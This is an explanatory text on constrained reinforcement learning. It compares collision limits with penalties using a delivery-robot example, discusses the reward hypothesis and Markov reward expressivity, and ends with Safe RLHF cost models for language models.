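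A limit on expected cost does not discourage harm below the limit. In the first version of the delivery task, the constrained robot hits ten people in 1,000 trips and gains 20 points in total, the reward for two deliveries. A designer can prevent this by combining the limit with a penalty. With P = 5, the short route returns 8.85, so the robot always takes the safe route and λ stays at zero.

The limit also applies to an average over starting points. If a robot starts from two depots equally often, a 1% limit allows a 2% collision rate from one and none from the other. Massiani and colleagues note that the best constrained policy can depend on how often each starting point occurs, whereas the best unconstrained policy does not. If the robot later starts more often from the riskier depot, its overall collision rate rises above 1% even with the same policy.

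Discounting can weaken the limit too. Achiam and colleagues discount costs the same way as rewards. At γ = 0.99, a collision after 100 steps counts as 0.37 of a collision, so a 1% limit on the discounted cost would permit an actual rate of 2.7% if every collision happened after 100 steps.

Some limits are impossible to meet. If even the safest policy hits someone on 2% of trips, a 1% limit makes λ rise at every update until training ends. The growing penalty does not make the robot safer once it has found that policy, and it makes the robot's value estimates less stable. A program can cap λ, but the designer then has to decide whether to use the robot at all.

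Like a penalty, a limit does not stop an agent from causing harm while it learns what is dangerous. CPO reduces violations during training but cannot rule them out, because it must estimate the cost from a limited number of trips.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that writing a cost function can be as difficult as writing a reward function. Separating cost from reward means the designer doesn't have to choose how much reward to subtract for harm, but they still have to decide what counts as harm and how much of it to allow.

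### Whether one number can express every goal

The choice between penalties and constraints is part of a wider dispute over the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. The hypothesis is that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If that is right, a constraint may be convenient, but some reward function could always express the same goal.

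*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when the hypothesis is true. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. It proves that a reward based only on the latest step can represent those preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

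| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C |
| Independence | mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better |
| Continuity | if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | putting the same step before two futures multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor γ, which may depend on the step |

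The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. On their own, they guarantee that a reward exists, but it may depend on the agent's whole history. With the fifth, the reward can be calculated from the latest step alone.

Bowling and colleagues show that constrained problems can break both independence and continuity. The delivery robot problem also breaks both. With a 1% limit on the collision rate, the designer prefers the safe route to the short one, because the short route exceeds the limit. Now suppose the robot takes the safe route on 90% of trips, and the designer chooses a route for the other 10%. Choosing the short route for those trips gives an overall collision rate of 0.5% and a return of 9.01, so the designer now prefers the short route, a reversal that independence does not allow.

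Let A be the best constrained policy, with a return of 9.02 and a risk of exactly 1%. Let B be the safe route and C the short route. The designer prefers A to B and B to C, so continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. None is, because even a tiny chance of C instead of A pushes the risk over the limit and makes the gamble worse than B.

The reversal may count against the limit or against the axioms, depending on why the designer set the limit. If 1% is a rough way of saying that collisions are bad, the reversal is a fault in the limit, since the harm from one more collision does not change suddenly at 1%. But if the law sets a maximum collision rate for the whole fleet, the designer has good reason to care about the overall rate, and the reversal follows from the law.

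Some people object to any trade of safety for speed. A designer who ranks every reduction in risk above every saving of time also violates continuity, because no amount of time saved can make up for a small increase in risk. A separate objection is that some values cannot be compared at all. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who writes a goal as a reward function has to reject both incomparable and incommensurable values, and asks designers to be aware of what they are giving up. The robot still has to choose a route, so a designer who refuses to compare injuries with delays needs some other rule, such as a limit or a strict order of priorities.

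In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Csaba Szepesvári makes a more practical case for constraints. He suggests that the problems people want to solve are usually easiest to specify with several objectives. This can be true even if a single reward could express the same goal in theory.

### Tasks that need memory

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis by looking for tasks that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, but may choose any of the four.

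A similar problem could arise for a delivery robot that passes through two corridors. To be predictable, it must keep left in both or right in both. Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and l₂ and r₂ those in the second. The returns are

- l₁ + l₂ or r₁ + r₂ for keeping to one side;
- l₁ + r₂ or r₁ + l₂ for switching sides.

Whatever rewards the designer chooses, the returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the returns of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

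Abel and colleagues also tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found sets that no reward function could express, and these were more common when the acceptable policies differed widely from each other. Their algorithm efficiently finds a suitable reward whenever one exists and reports when none does, but the designer has to know the environment exactly and list the acceptable policies. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them.

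If the state includes which side the robot used in the first corridor, the reward can penalise switching sides, and the corridor problem disappears. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about one of Abel's examples, which later work solved by adding information to the state. They dismiss another type of example, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, because the policies produce identical outcomes. A reward may therefore need memory, but these examples do not show that a single reward is inadequate.

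An agent may also need memory to avoid risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive either 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1. A designer who scores policies by subtracting more than twice the variance from the mean will prefer the second policy, which the agent can follow only if it remembers the first number.

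*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that Markov rewards work with many existing planning and learning algorithms, which is a practical reason to keep them. It also describes recent methods that track a running total and can pursue goals such as keeping that total within a range. A delivery robot using such a method could become more careful after each near miss.

At the other extreme, a reward can express any single policy that doesn't use randomness or memory. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) explains that the designer can give 1 for each action that matches the policy and −1 for every other action. But this requires the designer to already know the right action in every state, which makes reinforcement learning unnecessary.

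Adding memory to the state does not fully solve the 1% problem, because the limit applies to the probability of a collision across all trips, not to what happens on any one trip. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies a class of problems that includes constrained ones and shows that no fixed reward function can express the class in general. The reward in the title changes during training, as the Lagrangian multiplier does.

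### When a well-chosen penalty is enough

Nangue Tasse and colleagues accept the reward hypothesis and argue that designers should look for a better reward function instead of adding a separate cost and a new learning method. Their Minmax penalty, described earlier, is meant to make harm as unlikely as the environment allows. The theory of Massiani and colleagues supports this view for tasks in which the agent can avoid failure altogether. In those tasks, a limit of zero rules out every action that would make failure unavoidable. This leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, and a large enough penalty leads to the same optimal policies.

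Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are unsuitable for limits above zero, but the problem is less severe in tasks with many different decisions. Suppose the delivery robot serves five addresses equally often. Each has a safe route and a short route with a 5% collision risk, but the short routes save different numbers of steps. With R = 10 and c = 0.1, the two routes to an address break even when the penalty is 2 points for each step the short route saves, minus 10.

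| Address | Steps saved by the short route | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 6 |
| D | 9 | 8 |
| E | 10 | 10 |

With any penalty between 8 and 10, the robot takes the short route only to address E, so its overall collision rate is 1%. It does not have to choose routes at random. A fixed penalty can therefore achieve an intermediate level of risk if the designer can find the right range. The Lagrangian method finds that range automatically, but all the risk still falls on people near address E.

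The multiplier can also help a designer check whether the limit is sensible. If λ settles at 9, a collision counts the same as (10 + 9)/0.1 = 190 steps of delay, or just over three minutes if each step takes a second. A designer who finds that unacceptable for hitting a person should lower the limit or add a penalty. A non-zero limit still trades safety against speed, even though the designer never has to specify how much delay a collision is worth.

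### Cost models for language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they want a model to be both helpful and harmless. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which they would prefer. With a single reward model, each comparison combines helpfulness and harmlessness into one judgment, but the two can conflict. A detailed answer to a dangerous request may be more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

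Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements. The cost model gives positive scores to harmful responses and negative scores to harmless ones. They then used the Lagrangian method to increase the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses to their test prompts fell from about 53% to under 3%, and the model also became more helpful. Some of this improvement probably came from the new data they collected in each round. When they instead combined the two scores with fixed weights, a poorly chosen weight improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other.

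A limit on average cost lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. If a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −3 and 2, the average is −0.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in RLHF via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". Their method counts only positive costs, so the model gains nothing by being excessively cautious on harmless prompts.

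Chittepu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address the uncertainty in the measured average. They train the model against a limit stricter than the real one, then test with high statistical confidence whether its expected cost is within the real limit. The test relies on a learned cost model, so a harmful response that the cost model scores as harmless counts as safe.
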